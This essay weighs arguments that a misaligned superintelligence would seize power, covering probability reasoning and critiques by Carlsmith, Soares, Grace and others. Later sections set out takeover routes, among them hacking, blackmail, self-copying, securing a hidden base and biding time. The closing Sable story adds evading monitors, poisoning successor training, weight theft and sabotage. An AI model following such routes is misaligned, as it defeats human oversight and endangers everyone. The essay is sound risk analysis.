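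Absolute power is the one important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent of this kind would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for it and trying to get it is risky.

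One agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they will accept whatever any one of them suggests. Each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, so whether an AI that seeks power would disempower humans depends on how far its goals differ from theirs.

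### How misaligned is misaligned enough

A defender of the strongest claim can say that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has decent values, which a misaligned AI would lack. Thorstad answers that being misaligned doesn't imply this. He counts an AI as misaligned if its goals are undesirable from a human point of view, so an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would give it no evident reason to overthrow anybody. He suggests two stronger conditions that could support the argument. Under *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI regards some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. Under *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

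Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong. One system, rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such errors come from very simple systems and would not grow into indifference to human disempowerment in a system that understands what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

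That refusal is weak evidence about a superintelligence. It shows that the model could tell what people would want it to say, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to be excellent at that. Thorstad himself notes that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to further its goals by telling us.

Rapid swamping also depends on how much an AI can achieve. Suppose the theorem-proving AI considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing a million theorems. It would leave humans alone if taking power gained it a thousand extra theorems, but not if it gained a billion. The same values could therefore be harmless in a weak system and catastrophic in a superintelligence, provided that each new theorem is worth as much as the last and the aversion has a fixed weight. Thorstad's objection to robbing banks doesn't seem to have a fixed weight, or at least not one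 that the money in a bank could exceed. So the dispute is partly about which kind of aversion an AI would learn.

Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. She argues that humans differ in their values, and that an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to other people. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face looks wrong without a nose, but AI systems trained on pictures of faces almost never leave it out. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real goals could be almost anything. Her comparison with faces is weakest here,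 because a pretended value may look just like a real one and so be harder to spot than a missing nose.

### Systems without vast ambitions

Grace points out that a very capable AI might not be the determined planner with an open-ended goal described so far. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about some result without looking for new ways to do it. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and nothing in those rules would lead it to seize a power station. She imagines an economy full of systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable who forecasts demand and draws up plans but never considers manipulating everyone's brains. Businesses might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

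Competition has so far pushed developers to build AIs with more agency. In a February 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that companies want AIs that can run a business or design and carry out an experiment, which requires making plans and sticking to them. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for dangerous power-seeking. A system can tidy a house by following fixed rules because people already know how to do it, but to cure a disease that nobody can yet cure, it has to find a method itself.

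Goals might also emerge without anyone intending them. Bales and colleagues report the argument that training a system on complex tasks may lead it to pursue goals, because doing so is so useful for those tasks. A separate argument is that advanced AIs would come to maximise expected utility, because others could exploit any agent that did not. Bales and colleagues note that philosophers have challenged this inference, and that the researcher Eric Drexler thinks advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind is possible and desirable. They regard these debates as unsettled.

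Short-term goals would also remove much of the danger. Grace gives the example of a chess player who cares most about winning her current timed game, and so should not spend the time accumulating resources to invest in better chess. Carlsmith agrees that many useful tasks are too short to reward a grab for power, and he sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over unlimited periods. But people will want help growing a company over five years or managing a pension. An AI might also acquire a long-term goal by accident, for instance by interpreting "harmlessness" as a duty to minimise harm in the distant future. And a more capable AI could take power and use it faster, so a shorter-term goal could be enough to give it a reason to try.

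Finally, an AI's goals might be easy to satisfy. Grace mentions this possibility only in a footnote, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer it at length. A person wants a limited amount of oxygen and does not stockpile it, but may go on wanting wealth or a better world. They argue that an AI with many goals would likewise remain unsatisfied if it had even one that it could never completely fulfil. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend more resources on making sure it was red and on defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

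The car example works only if nothing weighs against those tiny gains in certainty. An AI with even a modest aversion to disempowering people would not do it for a billionth of a percentage point. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could make any such restraint last. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they say companies won't try, because neither they nor their users want an AI that is lazy about its work. If a company did try, they predict that training would produce only a superficial restraint, which would fail as the system grew more capable. They add that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to do its job. These predictions are based on how planning seems to work and can't yet be tested on a superintelligence. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that developers need not give AIs long-term goals that we would be happy to see pursued to the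 extreme. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability.

Even if AI systems with modest goals, such as promoting Walmart, were common, a single ambitious superintelligence might still be able to take over by itself. Defenders of the convergence claim could then accept much of what Grace says about typical systems, but they would still have to show that the modest systems could not stop the ambitious one.

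### If only the weaker claims hold

Suppose power is useful for most goals and many AIs would want some of it, but we have no general way to tell how far they would go to get it. Carlsmith treats the decision to seize power as a choice like any other. He compares it to an employee's decision about whether to steal $10 million from her company. She has to consider how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, what happens if she is caught, and how content she is with her job.

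In a simplified form, an AI would attempt a takeover if

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *V*

where *p* is its chance of success, *W* is the value it places on succeeding (less whatever it dislikes about the steps), *F* is the value of failing and *V* is the value of carrying on as it is. Let *W* be 100 and *F* be 0. An AI that rates its present situation at 60 needs a better than 60 per cent chance of success, and one that rates it at 99 needs better than 99 per cent.

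This suggests that raising *V* would make takeover less attractive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out which unintended things an AI wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, and provide them as long as they don't catch the AI misbehaving. The AI also has to trust the offer. If it is 90 per cent confident that the developers will keep their word, the 99 per cent threshold falls to about 89 per cent in Redwood's calculation. The preferences are also difficult to identify. When Redwood Research tried its procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having any preferences of its own.

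But if *p* is 99.9 per cent, the AI that rates its situation at 60 and the one that rates it at 99 will both attempt a takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument gets much of its force from cases like this, where a superintelligence has a decisive strategic advantage and can win easily by many different paths. It can then ignore the consequences of failure, and if it objects to one path it can probably find another that it minds less. Even a weak preference for having power is then enough to motivate a takeover. Redwood Research accepts that, under its own proposal, AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. If an AI has no such advantage, the weaker claims don't settle whether it would attempt a takeover, which depends on its particular goals and options. So the premise that an AI's goals would lead it to take power depends heavily on the premise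 that it could.

An AI that thought the world worse with humans out of power would not be tempted to take over, even if victory were easy. For that AI, *W* is lower than *V*, so no chance of success is high enough to make an attempt worthwhile. It could avoid lying or killing by choosing a different route, but every successful route would end in the outcome it objected to. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to acquire such an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to instil one that would last.

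## Whether many possible routes make the outcome likely

The fourth premise, that a misaligned superintelligence has a working route to decisive power and finds it, requires only one route to work. An argument of this kind is *disjunctive*, meaning that its conclusion follows if any one of several possibilities holds, whereas a *conjunctive* argument requires every one of several steps to hold. Someone who can get to town by bus, train or bicycle will probably arrive, while someone who has to catch a bus, then a ferry, then the last train may well not. Adding an alternative to a disjunctive argument can only raise the probability of its conclusion, and adding a step to a conjunctive one can only lower it.

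The case for the convergence claim needs all five of its premises to be true, and the routes are alternative ways for the fourth to be true. If someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other four are all true, and a 65 per cent chance that the fourth is true if they are, then the chance that all five are true is about 20 per cent. More routes might make the fourth premise certain, but they couldn't raise that chance above 30 per cent.

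### Ruin as the default

Soares believes that most possible outcomes are ruinous, and in 2022 he complained that people took him to be predicting an unlikely catastrophe. In his rough model, survival requires good technical solutions, well-run AI teams and global coordination, among other things. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) likewise calls disaster scenarios disjunctive, with many paths to disaster for every path to utopia. It quotes Jack Rabuck's reaction to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Rabuck thought the host pictured the end of humanity as a chain of many links, so that breaking any link would save us, while Yudkowsky pictured humanity's survival as the chain, so that breaking any link would doom us.

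An outcome that can come about in many ways may still be unlikely. Most arrangements of a car's parts won't drive, but most cars do, because people assemble them on purpose. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between an invented optimist and an invented pessimist, gives an example from machine learning. An astronomical number of functions fit any set of training data, and nearly all of them do something useless on new inputs. Trained networks still often handle new inputs well, because training favours simple functions.

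Soares's case therefore depends on how hard the steps to survival are and how badly he expects people to perform them. He accepts that excellent technical work might make up for poor coordination, and that a civilisation able to solve one of the problems would be more likely to solve the others. The chance of survival is then higher than the product of the chances of solving each problem, and it can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the US government's early response to COVID-19. One reader objected that the model assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is the premise in question here.

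### Carlsmith's six premises

Other researchers treat catastrophe as a chain of conditions that must all hold. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Such systems need not be superintelligent. He divided the risk up to 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

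The forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own figures for the same premises in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and Soares gave his, chosen off the cuff, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
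| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
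| All six | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Carlsmith's original overall estimate was about 5 per cent, but he was not confident in the numbers behind it. Low guesses for every premise gave about 0.1 per cent, and high guesses gave about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The fifth premise bears most directly on the convergence claim, because it concerns AIs whose power-seeking has already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought that was still far from a complete loss of human control. He gave the premise 40 per cent because people might respond effectively after such a disaster, especially if AI was improving slowly, though he was far from certain that they would. Soares gives it 95 per cent because he thinks few systems would be strong enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone.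 A quickly improving AI might pass through that range before it did any damage. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this and had been thinking of revising his figure.

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent and unintended disempowerment would drastically reduce the value of humanity's possible futures. He gives this a probability of 95 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for the possibility that it would not, perhaps because the AIs in charge created a good future themselves. The premise could hold even if nobody died. His estimate is 5.4 per cent for disempowerment alone and 5.1 per cent with this premise included.

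The convergence claim starts from a misaligned superintelligence, so it should be compared with Carlsmith's 40 per cent rather than his overall 5 per cent. Most of the doubt in the overall figure comes from his first four premises, which by his estimates have only a 13.5 per cent chance of all being true. Carlsmith says that assuming sufficiently advanced systems would raise his numbers.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

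Yudkowsky distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplied together, these give a chance of 1 in 64, or about 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent.

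Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes in estimates like this:

- **Conditioning too little.** People forget to assume that the earlier stages have gone through, or don't change their minds enough when they do. A candidate who has already beaten the odds four times is probably stronger than they thought.
- **Missing alternatives.** The outcome may be reachable without passing every stage on the list.
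- **Avoiding extreme figures.** Most people are reluctant to say 95 per cent, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, puts the criticism of Silver more carefully. He may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. His more likely error was thinking that Trump, after passing the first four stages, would still have only a 50% chance at each of the last two.

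Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5 per cent comes mostly from the method. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will end up near 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith also gave a three-premise version, which again came to about 5 per cent, but he had tried to make the two estimates agree. Soares got 77 per cent from the three premises and 69 per cent from the six. He took the gap as a sign that he had probably underestimated the later stages.

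The multiplication isn't the problem, as a reader of the *Generalization* dialogue pointed out. It is correct as long as each figure assumes the earlier steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. His example is a forecast that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating this as a single claim would hide how unlikely it is. He also doubts that many catastrophes would bypass his premises, since nearly any story in which AI disempowers humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage. Jeff Kaufman had earlier made a similar estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and Yudkowsky called that estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his figure for each step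 already assumed the earlier steps had happened, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

Conditioning can still make a large difference. A critic of the 2025 book estimates the risk in five steps:

1. Somebody builds superintelligent agents (90 per cent).
2. Ordinary training fails to align them (30 per cent).
3. More sophisticated methods fail too (30 per cent).
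4. People don't shut the AI down after a near miss (40 per cent).
5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80 per cent).

The product is 2.6 per cent. But if ordinary training had failed catastrophically, other methods might be more likely to fail too. An AI that had defeated both might also be good at hiding its intentions, so there might be no near miss to react to. Raising step 3 to 60 per cent and step 4 to 70 per cent increases the product to 9 per cent. The critic disagrees with the convergence claim at steps 4 and 5, which leave a 32 per cent chance of disaster once a misaligned superintelligence exists.

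Arguments for doom can contain the same mistakes. Soares illustrates a chain of conditions for survival by supposing that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these conditions have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent (figures he says are not his own), the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three, because a less competent field could still solve an easy problem.

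The pessimist in the *Generalization* dialogue argues that two dozen things might change once an AI is too strong to correct, and that people could not get them all right at the first attempt. The optimist agrees that 24 independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, have only a 29 per cent chance of all succeeding. But the optimist replies that the same reasoning would rule out image generators, which have to get hands, birds and colour combinations right. According to the optimist, people were able to build them because learning to draw one thing well is not independent of learning to draw another.

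*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the corresponding mistake with alternatives. Suppose there are ten routes, at most one of which could happen, and each has a true probability of 3 per cent. The total is 30 per cent. Somebody who estimates 6 per cent for each route, which seems just as modest, gets 60 per cent. People rarely write this sum out. More often they say only that the case is disjunctive, which makes the overestimate hard to notice.

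### What ten routes add up to

Imagine a list of ten routes to power, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. Those figures alone don't tell us the chance that at least one works:

- If the routes are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. At least one works with probability 65 per cent.
- If they are fully correlated, so that either all of them work or none does, the answer is 10 per cent.
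- If exactly one of them is bound to work, but nobody knows which, the answer is 100 per cent.

Real routes probably have some obstacles in common. Suppose that all ten depend on one condition, such as the AI being able to keep its hardware running without human workers, and that this condition has a probability of 1/3. If it holds, each route works with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, because 1/3 × 0.3 is 0.1. The chance that at least one works is

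1/3 × (1 − 0.7^10) = 1/3 × 0.972 ≈ 32 per cent

With twenty routes, the probability would be 33 per cent. Adding more routes could never raise it above a third, so after the first few, examining the condition is more useful than looking for another route.

Defenders of the convergence claim can reply that a superintelligence would almost certainly meet any condition that all the routes depend on. If so, the total probability could be high even with only a few routes. But showing this requires evidence about the condition itself, and adding more routes that depend on it would not provide any.

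The list may also be incomplete. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith granted that dangers nobody can think of now may be the largest category. An unknown route that didn't depend on the shared condition would raise the total probability, but we can't say by how much.

### Choosing a route

So far the calculation has treated routes like lottery tickets. A planner compares its options and picks one. If an AI chose at random among the ten independent routes and had a single attempt, it would succeed 10 per cent of the time. If it could tell exactly which routes would work, it would succeed whenever any of them did, which is 65 per cent of the time. In general, its chance of success with one attempt is

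P(some route works) × P(the AI finds one that works, given that one exists)

If the AI had an 80 per cent chance of finding a working route when one existed, its chance of success would fall from 65 per cent to 52. Greater intelligence should raise the chance of finding a working route, and might raise the chance that one exists if the AI could invent routes that nobody had listed. But in the example with a shared condition, even a perfect planner would succeed only 32 per cent of the time, because no route works in the other cases.

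An AI that found no working route to takeover could wait. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI with long-term aims might behave well long after its developers deploy it, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. It might act later, for example once other misaligned systems had disrupted human civilisation. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence that no route would ever become available.

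Trying several routes in turn is risky for the AI because a failed attempt can alert people. Suppose it has ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and can't tell which will work. If failure had no consequences, it could try them all and would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding. If each failure gave people a 50 per cent chance of shutting it down for good, its chance of success would fall to about 18 per cent. If the first failure always led to shutdown, it would be 10 per cent.

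A failed route can also be evidence that the remaining routes will fail. In the example with a shared condition, one failure lowers the next route's chance of success from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent, and five failures lower it to about 2 per cent, because each failure makes it less likely that the condition holds.

How much a failed takeover attempt would help people depends on how they responded. Carlsmith thinks there might well be increasingly severe failures that people contain, followed by product recalls, new laws or even international bans. He notes that accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power. Soares expects people to waste any warning, as he thinks they did after COVID-19, when they failed to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith asked him to imagine a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone brought it under control.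 Soares agreed that this might change attitudes, but thought it unlikely that an AI would be strong enough to do that and too weak to take over.

### Small risks over many systems and years

People trying to prevent a takeover have to succeed every time. Lifland argues that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. He thinks they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer anywhere deploys a system that does. If each of *n* systems independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

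1 − (1 − *p*)^n

A risk of 1 in 1,000 per system comes to 63 per cent over a thousand systems, and a risk of 1 per cent a year to about 40 per cent over 50 years.

These totals also assume that the risks are independent. If similar training makes the thousand systems either all safe or all dangerous, a thousand pose almost no more risk than one. The yearly risk might also fall. If it starts at 1 per cent and drops by a tenth each year, the total never reaches 10 per cent.

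Lifland therefore suggested thinking about "win conditions", as players do in strategy board games. One might be that the major developers agree to slow down while safer AIs watch for dangerous new ones. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys such a system is important. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future overall would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse obedient AIs.

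*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Powerful AIs might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the AIs that lack such goals. Any one of these is enough, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. One objection is that there may be other ways to survive, since several powerful AIs might hold one another in check, in which case these estimates would be too high.

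Soares's view that many things must go right together could be compatible with this, because each survival story can have its own list of requirements. A ban, for instance, would require many governments to agree and to keep enforcing it for as long as the danger lasted. The disagreement would then be over how hard each story is to bring about.

### Tracing pathways and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, decline to give an overall number. They trace possible pathways to disaster and ask at each transition what would cause it and what could stop it. One pathway runs roughly as follows:

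1. A hazardous process involving AI has serious effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread widely.
3. Attempts to stop them fail.
4. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
5. Survivors cannot preserve or restore what they need for a viable future, or everyone dies.

Each step needs its own evidence, so research on how failures spread through power grids and other networks would support only the second. Other pathways have different steps. Misuse, for example, doesn't require alignment to fail, because a person can misuse an AI that follows instructions perfectly.

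A single barrier can block several routes. Restricting what an AI can connect to, for example, might obstruct every route that begins with it acting online. A single weakness can also open several routes, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that layers of protection fail independently. If three safeguards each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that disables all three, the chance is at least 50 in 1,000.

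Their accounting also separates catastrophes from permanent losses. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and a 75 per cent chance that people would then avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The risk of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then 5 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people permanently lose control without such a catastrophe, the total risk is 8 per cent. An estimate that covered only catastrophes would miss the 3 per cent.

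This method is a good corrective to arguments that jump from "AI could cause enormous harm" to "AI will end human control". It is less reassuring about a superintelligence than about an accident such as a power grid failure, because a superintelligence could look for ways around safety systems, including pathways that nobody had thought to put on the diagram and block. But the possibility of an unlisted pathway is not evidence that one exists and works.

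### A hundred stories

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories might be even more convincing than the one in their book. Those stories, which they didn't have the time or space to write, would show how many different pathways lead to ruin and how narrow and fragile the pathways to a good future are.

A hundred such stories could show that ruin does not depend on one particular sequence of events, but not that it is likely, because the writers would have chosen which stories to tell. Air-crash investigators could describe a hundred real crashes, with causes ranging from ice to tired pilots, but nearly all flights land safely. Each detailed story is also improbable. If a hundred stories exclude one another and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming true, the chance that any of them does is 1 per cent. Each story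 may represent many more similar futures, but somebody would have to estimate their combined probability separately.

A hundred stories of humanity flourishing alongside superintelligence would likewise show only that people can imagine it. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write their own detailed story, and report that the optimistic ones tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful because it makes writers state assumptions that others can examine. Whether those assumptions are unrealistic depends on the book's general arguments.

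A better test would start with a set of scenarios that don't overlap and together cover every possible future. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project led by Sean Herrington, describes a tree of this general kind. Each branch gives the likelihood of a scenario and the likelihood of doom if it happens. Multiplying the two figures in each branch and adding the results gives the overall likelihood of doom.

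Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three possible beginnings: an early breakthrough, a long stall followed by a breakthrough, and a gradual spread of AI through the economy. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only possibilities and that each leads to a misaligned superintelligence. If the chance of disempowerment is 95 per cent after each beginning, the total is 95 per cent however likely each beginning is. This is what it would mean for almost all pathways to have the same endpoint. But if the beginnings have likelihoods of 30, 20 and 50 per cent, and the chances of disempowerment after them are 90, 70 and 30 per cent, the total is 56 per cent, and we would need to know which beginning to expect to judge the risk.

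## The routes to decisive power and what could block them

The chance that at least one route works depends on what each route needs and how much those needs overlap. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, lists what a superintelligence might do in a takeover attempt: get rich, persuade people, break into computers, copy itself, invent new technology, combine all of these, or do something nobody has thought of. We can't say what an unimagined route would need. The others come down to five routes, which an AI would probably combine because each supplies things the others lack.

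### What each route needs and gives

Superior technology is the most direct route, since an AI with a weapon that no army could withstand would need little else to win. The AI would first need the scientific ability to design the weapon and access to a laboratory or factory, either through robots or through people it had hired or persuaded. It could then use the weapon to disarm or destroy its opponents. But it might still depend on the people it had beaten for its survival, for example to repair power lines.

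To take control of computer systems, an AI needs a network connection and skill at finding security flaws. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, believes such flaws are widespread. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs infiltrating computers worldwide until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. This would give them private information, money and hardware for more copies of themselves. But they would still need people to do physical work, such as replacing failed parts in data centres, and those people could cut the power.

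To get rich, an AI would need something to sell and a way to hold the proceeds. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions in a way that didn't require being human. A rich AI could rent servers, hire staff and buy factories. But banks can freeze accounts and courts can seize property, so money would give an AI decisive power only if the AI used it to buy something people can't take back.

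An AI that relies on persuasion needs people to talk to and a good understanding of what motivates them. Paying people may be the simplest method, but Karnofsky also mentions deception, blackmail and honest promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Human allies can sign leases, carry things and give orders to other humans, but they can also change their minds or go to the police.

The last route is to run many copies of the AI. Anyone who can run one copy can run more if they have the computing power, and the copies can work on all the other routes at once. However, the copies have no bodies, and they stop running if their hardware stops.

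### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky thinks AIs could gain decisive power through numbers alone, even if none were cleverer than a skilled human. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and estimates how many copies its developers could run. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036.

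1. Training the AI takes about 10^30 basic arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computation that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work.

Whoever trained the AI could use the same amount of computing power to run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

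The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run each copy. If training took a thousandth as much computation and the computation per copy stayed the same, the total would be about 300,000 copies, in line with Dung's estimate of hundreds of thousands.

Karnofsky explains the danger of a large number of AI copies by comparing them to highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. These humans are about as numerous as we are and are multiplying quickly. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to do this and coordinate with one another. Whether other AIs might side with humans is a separate question.

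To the objection that people could switch off the servers, Karnofsky replies that the AIs would look for a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent one so that it officially belonged to people. AIs inside a company could appear to be earning profits while using its servers for their own plans. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. Until they had such a base, they would mostly behave well, like a population that puts up with its rulers until it has a real chance of overthrowing them.

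Keeping the number of AIs small might not help. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computing power and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and grow from there.

The calculation measures the AIs' labour, which would not by itself give them power. Three hundred million remote workers could do a vast amount of research and trading, but they would depend on buildings that people own and electricity that people supply. Karnofsky's case therefore depends more on the AIs getting a headquarters than on the calculation. He admits that his account of how they would get one is speculative, and asks readers not to count on any particular way of stopping them.

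### How much of an advantage an AI needs

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a book chapter by Kaj Sotala, examines how strong an AI would have to be to pose such a risk. He summarised it in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). Bostrom had defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other strengths that makes complete world domination possible. Sotala adds a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

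If a rival AI is also preparing, an AI with only a major advantage can have reason to act before it gains a decisive one. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it acts today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year. If there is a 75 per cent chance that its rival moves first in the meantime and wins, waiting leaves it with a 15 per cent chance (0.25 × 60 per cent). It does better by acting now, although it will probably fail. In the scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many half-capable systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

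He also doubts that an AI would need to be superintelligent. It might need only a few *crucial capabilities*, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and could be mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be at these depends on how good the defences are. Enormous damage doesn't always require unusual intelligence either, since anyone authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war.

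An AI may not need to escape either. Sotala lists reasons why people might free one deliberately: profit, crime, ethical conviction, desperation, or confidence that it is safe. An AI could also be in control while officially confined. For example, if it only advised a company but had never been wrong, nobody would risk their job by ignoring it. In one of his scenarios, Google follows such an AI's advice until no one can restrain the company, while the AI's code quietly sabotages everyone else's AI projects.

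Under Sotala's distinction, an AI with a major advantage could kill tens of millions of people and then lose. That would be a disaster, but it wouldn't support the convergence claim. Sotala suggests, though, that such a disaster could leave institutions in turmoil, which might make them less able to handle the next dangerous AI.

### The Sable story

The story about Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how the routes might fit together. SuperSummary's study guide to the book follows the story chapter by chapter.

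A company called Galvanic trains Sable, which has a long-term memory, reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and thinks better when it runs on more machines. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 specialised chips to work on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out. Within an hour Sable's thinking has changed so much that the company's monitors no longer detect thoughts about escape. Sable has no internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train future versions on its successful reasoning, so it plants thoughts in that reasoning that will make those versions cooperate. It proves several modest theorems and leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone to avoid attention.

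Galvanic then releases Sable to companies, and the copies begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. This copy holds off on making itself more intelligent because doing so could change its goals. Instead, it secretly replaces Galvanic's next public model with its own design. Over the following months, the copies earn money as remote freelancers, befriend lonely people, promote robotics, gain access to biological laboratories and sabotage rival AI projects.

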